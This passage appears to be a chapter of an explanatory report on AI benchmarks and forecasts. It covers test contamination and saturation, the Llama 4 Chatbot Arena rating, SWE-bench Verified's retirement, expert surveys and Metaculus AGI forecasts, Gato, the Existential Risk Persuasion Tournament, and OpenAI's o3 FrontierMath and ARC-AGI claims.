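Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on enormous amounts of web text and people post test questions online. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, in GPT-4's training data and left that benchmark out of its results. It also checked the exams it gave GPT-4 for questions the model had seen in training, and reported the lower of the scores with and without those questions. Such checks help, but they can miss paraphrased questions, and outsiders cannot repeat them without the training data. Developers can also raise a score without leaking any questions by training on practice problems that closely resemble the benchmark.

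### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers have responded to saturation mainly by writing harder tests. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, appeared in 2018. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which introduced its replacement, reported that by July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4 on GLUE, against an estimated 87.1 for non-experts. Less than two years after SuperGLUE appeared, a Microsoft model had scored 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for people, according to AI Index (2021), an annual review of the field. The review added that AI had passed the human average across the suite but not the human score on every task, a qualification that many news stories about benchmarks left out.

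The people who designed these tests were generally not too optimistic about AI. Wang and colleagues noted that the best system scored 86.3% at judging whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 93.6% for people, and expected the remaining gap to be difficult to close. By 2023 a system had reached 96.0%. Progress in mathematics was even faster. In 2023, Declerck and colleagues set aside a test of mathematical word problems because systems scored 54.2% and people scored 87%. Two years later, leading systems performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

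MMLU, introduced in 2020, replaced SuperGLUE as the usual headline benchmark. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" gave two figures for human accuracy, 34.5% for ordinary crowd workers and an estimated 89.8% for experts in each subject. GPT-3 exceeded the first figure in 2020, and leading models reached the second in about 2024. Either figure could reasonably count as human level, but no single person is an expert in all 57 subjects.

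Humanity's Last Exam followed in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 difficult questions from specialists around the world, keeping mainly those that leading models got wrong. This selection nearly guaranteed low initial scores, which were under 10%. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5% without using tools.

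Errors in the exam's answer key may also limit how high an accurate system can score. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of its chemistry and biology answers. Questions that very few people can answer are hard to check, so this problem is likely to grow as benchmarks get more difficult.

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the exam as an example of how benchmarks feed myths about human-like AI. It quotes the exam's creators as saying that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended questions. But the creators added that such a score would not, by itself, show an ability to do independent research or amount to AGI.

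Branford and Kraft make a stronger point about construct validity. They describe a review of 445 language model benchmarks, in which more than half used a disputed definition of the ability being tested or none at all, and nearly half offered no evidence or argument that they measured it. Their conclusion that many benchmarks are largely useless goes too far, because a test can track real progress even if its developers never justified it. As scores rose in recent years, there were also large gains in what models could do.

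### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

A sound test can still mislead people if developers choose which results to publish. Chatbot Arena, a popular site, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those used in chess.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena rating of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. The rating belonged to an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, but many readers assumed the rating applied to the model they could download. LMArena later ranked the downloadable version 32nd. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has since said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks, as Branford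 and Kraft recount.

Developers could also test many versions privately and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before Llama 4 came out. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but picking the highest of several noisy ratings tends to overstate a model's ability. If all 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

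Even a fair rating from this site only measures which replies people like. Users may prefer a friendly, confident answer to a correct one, and few check the facts before voting. The episode is weak evidence about AI progress in general, since Meta's rivals did have better models.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model must change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, after human programmers had screened the problems. It became the standard measure of coding ability.

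In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that its models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem descriptions from memory. The problems and their fixes had been public for years, so the models had probably been trained on them.

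Bad tests lowered scores, while memorized solutions raised them. Contamination had made the scores unreliable, but coding ability was improving quickly. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could look like a slowdown in AI coding. In the same month, however, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Measured time horizons have grown much longer since then.

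### Comparing AI with the whole human population

Most of these disputes come down to which people the baseline should represent. Romero and colleagues propose using everyone in the world. They rate the difficulty of a question by the share of the world's population, p, who would answer it correctly:

L = −log₁₀(p)

A question that 10% of people can answer is at level 1, one that 1% can answer is at level 2, and so on. Each of 18 abilities and types of knowledge has its own rating, because a single score can hide large differences between them. For example, leading models in early 2026 could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

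Nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate how the whole world would do, based on results from school assessments and reasoning tests. They gave the model each question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and the model adjusted that rate for differences in age, education, health and language.

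To check the method, they had language models use the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, to predict the results of everyone who took the same test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, about half the error from using the subgroup's results unadjusted. On an international test of school mathematics and science, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted results. The adjustment therefore seems to have made the ranking of questions worse on the test with more varied countries and content, which is a bad sign for extending the method to the world.

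Comparing AI with all adults worldwide would also make some claims sound more impressive. Most adults could not pass an American bar exam or translate a Chinese newspaper, so GPT-4 would rank far above the 90th percentile of humanity in law, and Microsoft's 2018 system would easily beat the average person at translation. This baseline could help compare abilities with each other, but for forecasting when AI could replace lawyers or translators, the relevant comparison is still with people who do those jobs.

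## How expert surveys and forecasting platforms responded, 2016 to 2024

Records of expert opinion are much better for the past decade than for Deep Blue's time because researchers and forecasting platforms asked the same date-specific questions several times. The answers show when forecasts changed, though not always why.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed people who had recently published at leading machine learning venues, using almost identical questions each time. The table gives the years in which the average forecast reached the stated probability.

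| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 (21%) | 738 (17%) | 2,778 (15%) |
| 10% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI (all tasks) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance of automating all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. During those years companies announced human parity in translation and reading, and GPT-3 appeared. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reported a separate survey from 2019, also put the 50% date at 2060, though it used a somewhat different definition. The overclaims of this period did not visibly pull expert timelines forward, and the real progress had little visible effect either.

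The forecast date then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and researchers could try both. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. Respondents were most likely reacting to the new models, although nobody asked them directly.

Respondents' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. A respondent who worked out the HLMI date from the individual tasks would be very unlikely to move it by 13 years. The HLMI answers probably reflect a general impression of the field as much as a calculation.

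Changes in forecast timelines are easy to misreport. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only about two years earlier. Later that year, one team in a forecasting tournament cited the eight-year change as a reason to expect AI sooner.

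Concern about safety grew without any such change in timelines. In 2016, 49% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority, and by 2022, 69% did. Evidently, things other than shorter timelines can also make researchers more worried.

### How wording changed the dates

In every survey, the forecast date for automating all occupations was more than 60 years later than the date for automating all tasks. Grace and colleagues asked different people each question, and they suggest several possible reasons for the gap. Those asked about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have thought more about physical work, or about when employers would adopt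 the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents estimated the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half estimated its probability by a given year. In 2023 the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, and the second group gave it a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they combine the two sets of answers with equal weight.

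This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 13-year change is still meaningful, because both surveys combined the two forms in the same way, and even 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. But the exact year that newspapers quote depends heavily on how the researchers asked the question.

Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In the 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, people who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. Seniority and number of citations made no clear difference.

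### How the dated milestones turned out

The 2016 survey also asked when 32 narrower milestones would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve them within a year if it chose to. Readers can score these forecasts only if they read the milestones' full descriptions.

Go is the best example. The survey's milestone "Go (same training as human)" required a program to beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played. Respondents gave a 50% chance of this happening by about 2034. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey began, but it did not meet the milestone because it had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played about 50,000 in his life. Anyone who shortened the milestone to "beat the best Go players" would wrongly conclude that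 the experts had missed a result that had already happened.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) checked all 32 of the survey's milestones in February 2023. He estimated that the surveyed researchers had expected about nine to be met by then, and judged that ten had been, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

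Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. The score was 0.21 after he changed his mind about two milestones and corrected it. It would have been 0.26 if every forecast had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if every forecast had been sooner by the same factor. So the researchers were about right on the overall pace.

They were less good at predicting which milestones would come first. Someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would be met, and gave each a 31% chance, would have had almost the same score:

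(10 × 0.69² + 22 × 0.31²) / 32 ≈ 0.21

Levermore's method rounded many probabilities down, which probably made the researchers look slightly worse than they were.

By late 2026 the errors are much larger and go in both directions. The table adds one milestone from the 2023 survey. The table covers only a selection of milestones, so it can't be used to calculate an overall score.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% date | Position in late 2026 |
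|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store worker | 2016 | 2022 | Missed its date |
| Write simple algorithms in Python from a specification and examples | 2016 | 2024 | Met by 2023 |
| Write a high school history essay that gets high grades | 2016 | 2026 | Met by 2023 |
| Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 2016 | 2034 | No known success |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Met in 2025 |
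| Build a website that takes payments, without further human input | 2023 | By 2028 | Met early |

The forecasts for mathematics were the furthest off. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in November 2025 that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, on which the best human score was 90. The 2016 respondents had expected AI to write a bestselling novel before it could do this.

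The 2022 survey went out of date even faster. Respondents had expected it to be years before AI could write school essays or answer open-ended factual questions. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months of the survey.

### Metaculus and "weakly general AI"

Surveys come years apart, but people can change their forecasts on a platform such as Metaculus whenever they like. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a community prediction and scores people on their accuracy. One of its most quoted questions asks when the first "weakly general AI" will be publicly known. A single system has to do four things:

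- Pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal.
- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas. These are questions about ambiguous sentences, such as whether "it" means the piano or the van in "The piano didn't fit in the van because it was too big".
- Score as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages.
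- Learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The rules, which the software designer Andy Matuschak reproduces in his notes, exclude a collection of specialized programs joined together. The system must be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an exam question, for example.

Metaculus described all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated person. A person who can do them can usually also learn a new job, remember last week's work and recover from a mistake, but the same can't be inferred about a machine. A developer could train one network on conversations, Winograd schemas, exam pages and Atari games, and it could meet every condition while being unable to do ordinary office work.

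A more general system could also fail to meet the question's conditions. Few developers care about the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a model able to learn it might go untested for years. In February 2026, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four conditions as met, all but the Atari game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited three different models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, although the rules require a single system. By then AI systems were doing professional programming work, which the question doesn't mention.

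Forecasters disagreed about which condition for weak AGI would be hardest to meet. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the Turing test, the only condition with an opponent trying to make the system fail. A trader on a betting site, in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, bet against an early date because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. The trader was closer to the truth. The community's date is therefore largely a forecast about the Atari game, though people quote it as a forecast of AGI.

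### Gato and the fall in the Metaculus forecast

In May 2022 DeepMind announced Gato, a single neural network trained on 604 tasks. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reported that it could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

Gato worked much like a language model. The team converted words, pieces of images, button presses and robot joint movements into a single sequence of units called tokens. The network learned to predict the next word or action from what came before. In a game, the software carried out the predicted action and added the new screen to the sequence, and the network then predicted the next action.

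Most of the data on games and simulated robots came from specialist programs. The team recorded these programs while they were still training, kept the more successful attempts, and trained Gato to imitate them. Reed and colleagues then measured Gato's performance on a scale from random behavior to the specialist's best level:

score = (Gato − random) / (specialist − random)

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, but not on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The specialist agents that produced its Atari data still played better. Gato also made obvious mistakes with images. Its sample captions for one photograph included "Man biting a kite while standing on a construction site" and another that described a truck.

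The paper was fairly careful. It presented Gato as a test of whether one network could learn many tasks, and proposed that more data and computing power would extend the range. Nando de Freitas, one of its senior authors, went much further on Twitter. He wrote "The Game is Over!" and added that the remaining work was mostly making such models bigger, safer, faster and more efficient. But when someone asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, he replied "Far still."

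The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in an essay, *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, that larger models kept making the same kinds of error, including in Gato's captions, and that nobody had shown scale alone would remove them. On the evidence of May 2022, he was right. Gato had 1.2 billion parameters and imitated specialist systems, usually performing worse than they did, so its results could not show that the main problems of AI were solved.

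De Freitas was still closer to the truth about the direction of research. Single models trained on many kinds of data did become far more capable, in large part because of greater scale. But the most general systems grew out of language models, not from copying hundreds of specialist game players, and they relied on new training methods as well as more computing power. DeepMind reused Gato's training procedure mainly for robots. *RoboCat* (2023) describes a successor that learned 253 robot tasks and generated some of its own practice data.

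In 2022, the Metaculus forecast moved to a much earlier date. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* with others recorded at the time.

| When people made the forecast | Median date for weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 |
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Spring 2022 | 2042 |
| End of October 2022 | 2028 |
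| Spring 2023 | January 2026 |

One forecaster described moving from 2034 to 2026 because of Gato. This person had doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system, and Gato removed the doubt. The reasoning makes sense for this particular question. Suppose that a forecaster sees a 70% chance that all four abilities will be achievable by 2030, and a 40% chance that someone will then put them in one system:

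0.70 × 0.40 = 28%

If Gato raises the second figure to 90%, the forecast more than doubles, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about the abilities themselves:

0.70 × 0.90 = 63%

The forecaster overstated the evidence by writing that Gato did exactly these tasks, when it met none of the four conditions. Even so, this generous reading led to a more accurate forecast than a cautious one would have. The forecaster's date of 2026 now looks much better than the community's earlier 2042, since three of the conditions had arguably been met by the start of 2026.

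Gato's effect on the community as a whole is much harder to determine. Google had announced PaLM, a very large language model, about five weeks earlier. In June another Google model, Minerva, scored 50% on a set of difficult competition problems, which was more directly relevant to the SAT condition. The median had also moved from 2047 to 2042 before most people had heard of Gato.

Metaculus has a stricter AGI question, whose criteria include passing a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Chris_Leong, 2023), gwern noticed that forecasts on this question drifted later throughout 2021 and seemed to reverse that December, before either PaLM or Gato. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to identify the month, and suggested that forecasters might have been reacting to early reports that models reason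 better when they write out intermediate steps.

The median forecast can change because new people join or because forecasters copy each other, as well as because of new evidence. The forecaster who moved to 2026 admitted to deferring somewhat to the community, and the number of people forecasting on the weaker question grew from about 20 to 747.

The forecasts were also inconsistent with one another. In March 2023, Metaculus users expected about eight years between weak and strong AGI, but only three and a half between weak AGI and superintelligence, even though superintelligence should come after both. Extrapolating from a steep fall in a forecast is unreliable. Another commenter extended a straight line fitted to the falling dates. This gave an AGI date of October 2025 using all the data, but 31 October 2023 using only the data since the start of 2022.

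### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

While the Metaculus dates were falling, a group with better forecasting credentials was far more cautious. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts on AI or other large risks. Participants forecast individually, then discussed their forecasts in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

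The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT came out. Superforecasters and AI experts forecast when an advanced AI system would exist, under conditions somewhat harder to meet than those for Metaculus's weakly general AI. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, while the AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave 9%.

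By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that each group had given to the actual results on four measures of AI progress. These include MATH, a set of high school competition problems, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages.

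| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions. The questions were closely related, since better language models improved every score, so the misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be. An event given a 2.3% chance can also happen even if the forecast was reasonable. But the superforecasters had an earlier warning from a 2021 contest. As Cotra and Piper recount, superforecasters in that contest predicted that the best model would score about 13% on MATH by June 2022 and thought more than 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%. On MMLU they predicted 57%, and the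 best model scored 68%.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, so expecting little change usually worked, but it worked badly for AI, which was changing much faster than most of the other subjects.

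The tournament results do not show whose long-term forecasts to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk. Participants also gave inconsistent answers about AGI. In a survey after the tournament, about 26% of superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years.

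### Did memories of past hype make forecasters cautious?

In 2022, some tournament participants gave past hype as a reason for predicting later AI timelines. Hadshar quotes team summaries that mention "previous bold claims on impending AGI", such as Kurzweil's, and about 75 years of optimistic predictions. One team noted that AI had missed its forecast dates before, and another wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had usually been far too optimistic.

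It is less clear how much the comments about hype affected the forecasts. The summaries list arguments without showing how much weight anyone gave them. The same teams also doubted that larger models would be enough, expected shortages of data and money, and thought it would be hard to combine many abilities in one system. The comments about hype also come from questions on AGI and catastrophic risk, so they do not directly explain why forecasters gave such low probabilities to particular scores on MATH or MMLU.

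Recent milestones, by contrast, pushed forecasts earlier. One team cited Gato as a reason for earlier dates, along with the Metaculus forecast, which it said had moved six years closer that year. If Gato had helped move the Metaculus forecast, the team was partly counting the same evidence twice.

The tournament's results on climate technology suggest that superforecasters did not distrust technological promises in general. Green technology has also been heavily hyped, and they were too optimistic about it. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

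People without any obvious distrust of AI made the same mistake about benchmarks. Jacob Steinhardt, the machine learning professor who organized the 2021 contest, had expected even slower progress on MATH than the superforecasters did. The researchers who created MATH had found that scores rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that large gains would need better algorithms. Anyone who extended that trend would have made a low forecast without thinking about the 1960s.

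Convergence among the superforecasters may also have contributed. During the tournament, the spread of their dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have deferred to each other, as a commenter on Cotra and Piper's article suspected, or they may have found the same arguments convincing.

Some anecdotal evidence suggests that hype delayed people's reactions to real progress. A commenter on Chris_Leong's post wrote that, before the public could use the new models, news about AGI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams. According to the commenter, only direct use let people tell GPT-4, which worked, from IBM's Watson, which evidently did not. This account fits the timing of the 13-year change in the researchers' survey, but so do many other explanations. A better test, which no one is known to have run, would remind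 some forecasters of past failures but not others and compare their predicted dates.

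## The o3 announcement and AI timelines since December 2024

A survey on AI progress was open when OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, so researchers have forecasts from just before and just after the announcement. They seldom have both for a milestone claim. Because parts of the announcement were inflated, the survey gives some idea of how an overclaim affects forecasts.

### What OpenAI announced

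o3 is a reasoning model, meaning a language model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI reported its scores on two benchmarks where earlier language models had done very badly.

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Each has an answer that a computer can check, such as a number or a matrix. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them unpublished so that models would not be trained on them. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, as saying that every existing model scored under 2%, while o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is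 the computing power a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the power used to train it.

ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles. A system sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 solved 75.7% of 100 unpublished puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 5%.

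The 5% baseline made the jump look larger than it was. Simple programs that searched through possible rules had reached up to 50% years earlier, and a combination of low-compute competition entries could now score 81% on a similar set of puzzles. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the benchmark's public practice puzzles. But the older programs could only solve ARC puzzles, while o3 was a general language model. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, called the result "a genuine breakthrough", but wrote that he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles.

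### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the benchmark's 300 core problems and could see the problems and solutions. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this. Epoch AI asked before launching the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

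Epoch AI then disclosed OpenAI's funding but not OpenAI's access to the problems. The access became public in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. The contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have done so more systematically.

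*'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) quotes an apology from Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, who said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the benchmark's problems. He also said that a held-out set of problems, hidden from the developer, allowed Epoch AI to check scores independently. But Epoch AI was still finalizing this 50-problem set, so nobody had used it to check o3. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that he believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet.

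Gary Marcus, who had also criticized the claims about Gato, accused OpenAI of designing the presentation to make it look closer to AGI than it was. There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the FrontierMath problems. Access to them could still have helped, since a company that knows what a test contains can prepare for similar problems or choose the settings that suit it. Our World in Data now mentions OpenAI's funding alongside its chart of FrontierMath scores.

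### The model that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and the two organizations behind the benchmarks tested it.

| Benchmark | Version announced in December 2024 | Version released in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10%, and 18.7% at most in later tests |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor | Not tested | Under 3% |

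Epoch AI published its FrontierMath result for o3 on April 18, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. OpenAI had published both a higher score and a lower one in December, and the lower one roughly matched Epoch AI's result, as BusinessGhana points out, but most people repeated the higher one. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had since made the model cheaper and generally more useful, which could change its scores, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. Epoch AI had also updated the benchmark by then, so its score and OpenAI's are not based on exactly the same problems.

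OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) adds that the released model had less computing power available, and that OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products but had not trained it directly on the puzzles. The 41% and 53% came from o3's low and medium reasoning settings. On the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to rank that score because the puzzles that came back first tended to be easier. If every missing answer counted as wrong, the score would be about 30%.

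Estimates of the December test's cost also changed. ARC Prize did not at first give a price for the most expensive runs, and Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted only that they used about 172 times as much computing as the cheaper ones. An early estimate was about $3,000 per puzzle. In spring 2025 ARC Prize raised it to perhaps $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. ARC Prize's page now lists $4,560.

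The amount of computing was the same in all three estimates. o3 had produced 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles, or 57 million for each, and ARC Prize multiplied this by the price of whichever OpenAI model seemed most similar. At $80 per million tokens, the calculation is:

57 × $80 = $4,560

A person would have solved a puzzle for about $5, so by any of these estimates the 87.5% score cost hundreds or thousands of times as much as human work.

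### Sorting out the o3 claims

Hardly anything that OpenAI said on December 20 has turned out to be false. A version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in a test run by ARC Prize. Nobody outside OpenAI has reproduced the 25% score, but Chen mentioned the heavy computing behind it, and Glazer later found the high scores plausible. Many listeners wrongly inferred that the o3 they would soon be able to use could solve a quarter of the problems.

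However, OpenAI did not explain the exact settings behind the 25% score, and the public learned only a month later that the company had the answers to most of the problems. A forecaster who had known this would have been right to trust the score less, even if it was accurate.

Most of the drop in scores between December and April came from testing a different model with less computing power, so the April scores are not a correction of the December ones. The December scores are better evidence of what AI could do at great expense, and the April scores of what customers could get.

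Results for o3-mini, a smaller model, show how much the settings mattered. OpenAI reported that the model solved 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured 11%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a forum post from early 2025, Glazer wrote that the model's reasoning in the high-scoring run was extremely long, and that it often caught its errors and tried again until it found an answer. This suggests that OpenAI got the higher score by letting the model reason for longer, which is a real ability but not one that the public could use.

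The post is mainly about what people inferred from the 25%. Its author, a former medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was alarmed by the score and asked Glazer about it the next day. Glazer expected o3 to win an Olympiad gold medal easily. But when o3-mini came out, the author could not get it to solve a single recent Olympiad problem, and judged it slightly worse than he had been in ninth grade. He suspected that the type of question explained the difference. FrontierMath requires only a final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by calculation or an informed guess, while Olympiad problems require a proof.

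Glazer's inference was wrong about the models of early 2025, but systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard only a few months later, in July 2025.

### The AI 2025 survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people conducted between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Respondents predicted, among other things, the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025. When those who answered before December 20 made their predictions, the best known score was 2%. After that date, the organizers listed o3 at 24%, slightly below OpenAI's figure, because they adjusted for cost and marked the result as unconfirmed.

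The final result was 40.7%. Epoch AI, which analyzed the survey, wrote that the median forecast from before the announcement was "around 30%" too low and the median from afterward around 10% too high. These could be percentages of the result or percentage points. If the earlier forecast was 30% below 40.7 in relative terms, it was:

40.7 × 0.70 ≈ 28.5%

But Binksmith and colleagues state that o3's 24% had already exceeded the earlier median, so 28.5% is too high for that median. Epoch AI must have meant percentage points for the earlier group, and presumably for both. On that reading, the medians were roughly as follows.

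| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate median forecast | 11% | 51% |
| Actual result | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Error | 30 points too low | 10 points too high |

The partly inflated claim therefore seems to have improved forecasts. The typical error fell by about two-thirds, although people overreacted. The median of all respondents, 40%, was close to the actual result, but it combines a group whose forecasts were much too low with a larger group whose forecasts were somewhat too high.

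A more modest announcement might have helped forecasters less. The later group's median was about twice the 24% that the organizers listed. If OpenAI had announced only its lower score of about 10%, and respondents had doubled that too, they would have predicted about 20% and been 20 points too low. This is a guess about how people would have reacted, but it shows how an exaggeration can offset another mistake. Forecasters had underestimated how quickly models would improve, and a score that few could reproduce happened to raise their forecasts.

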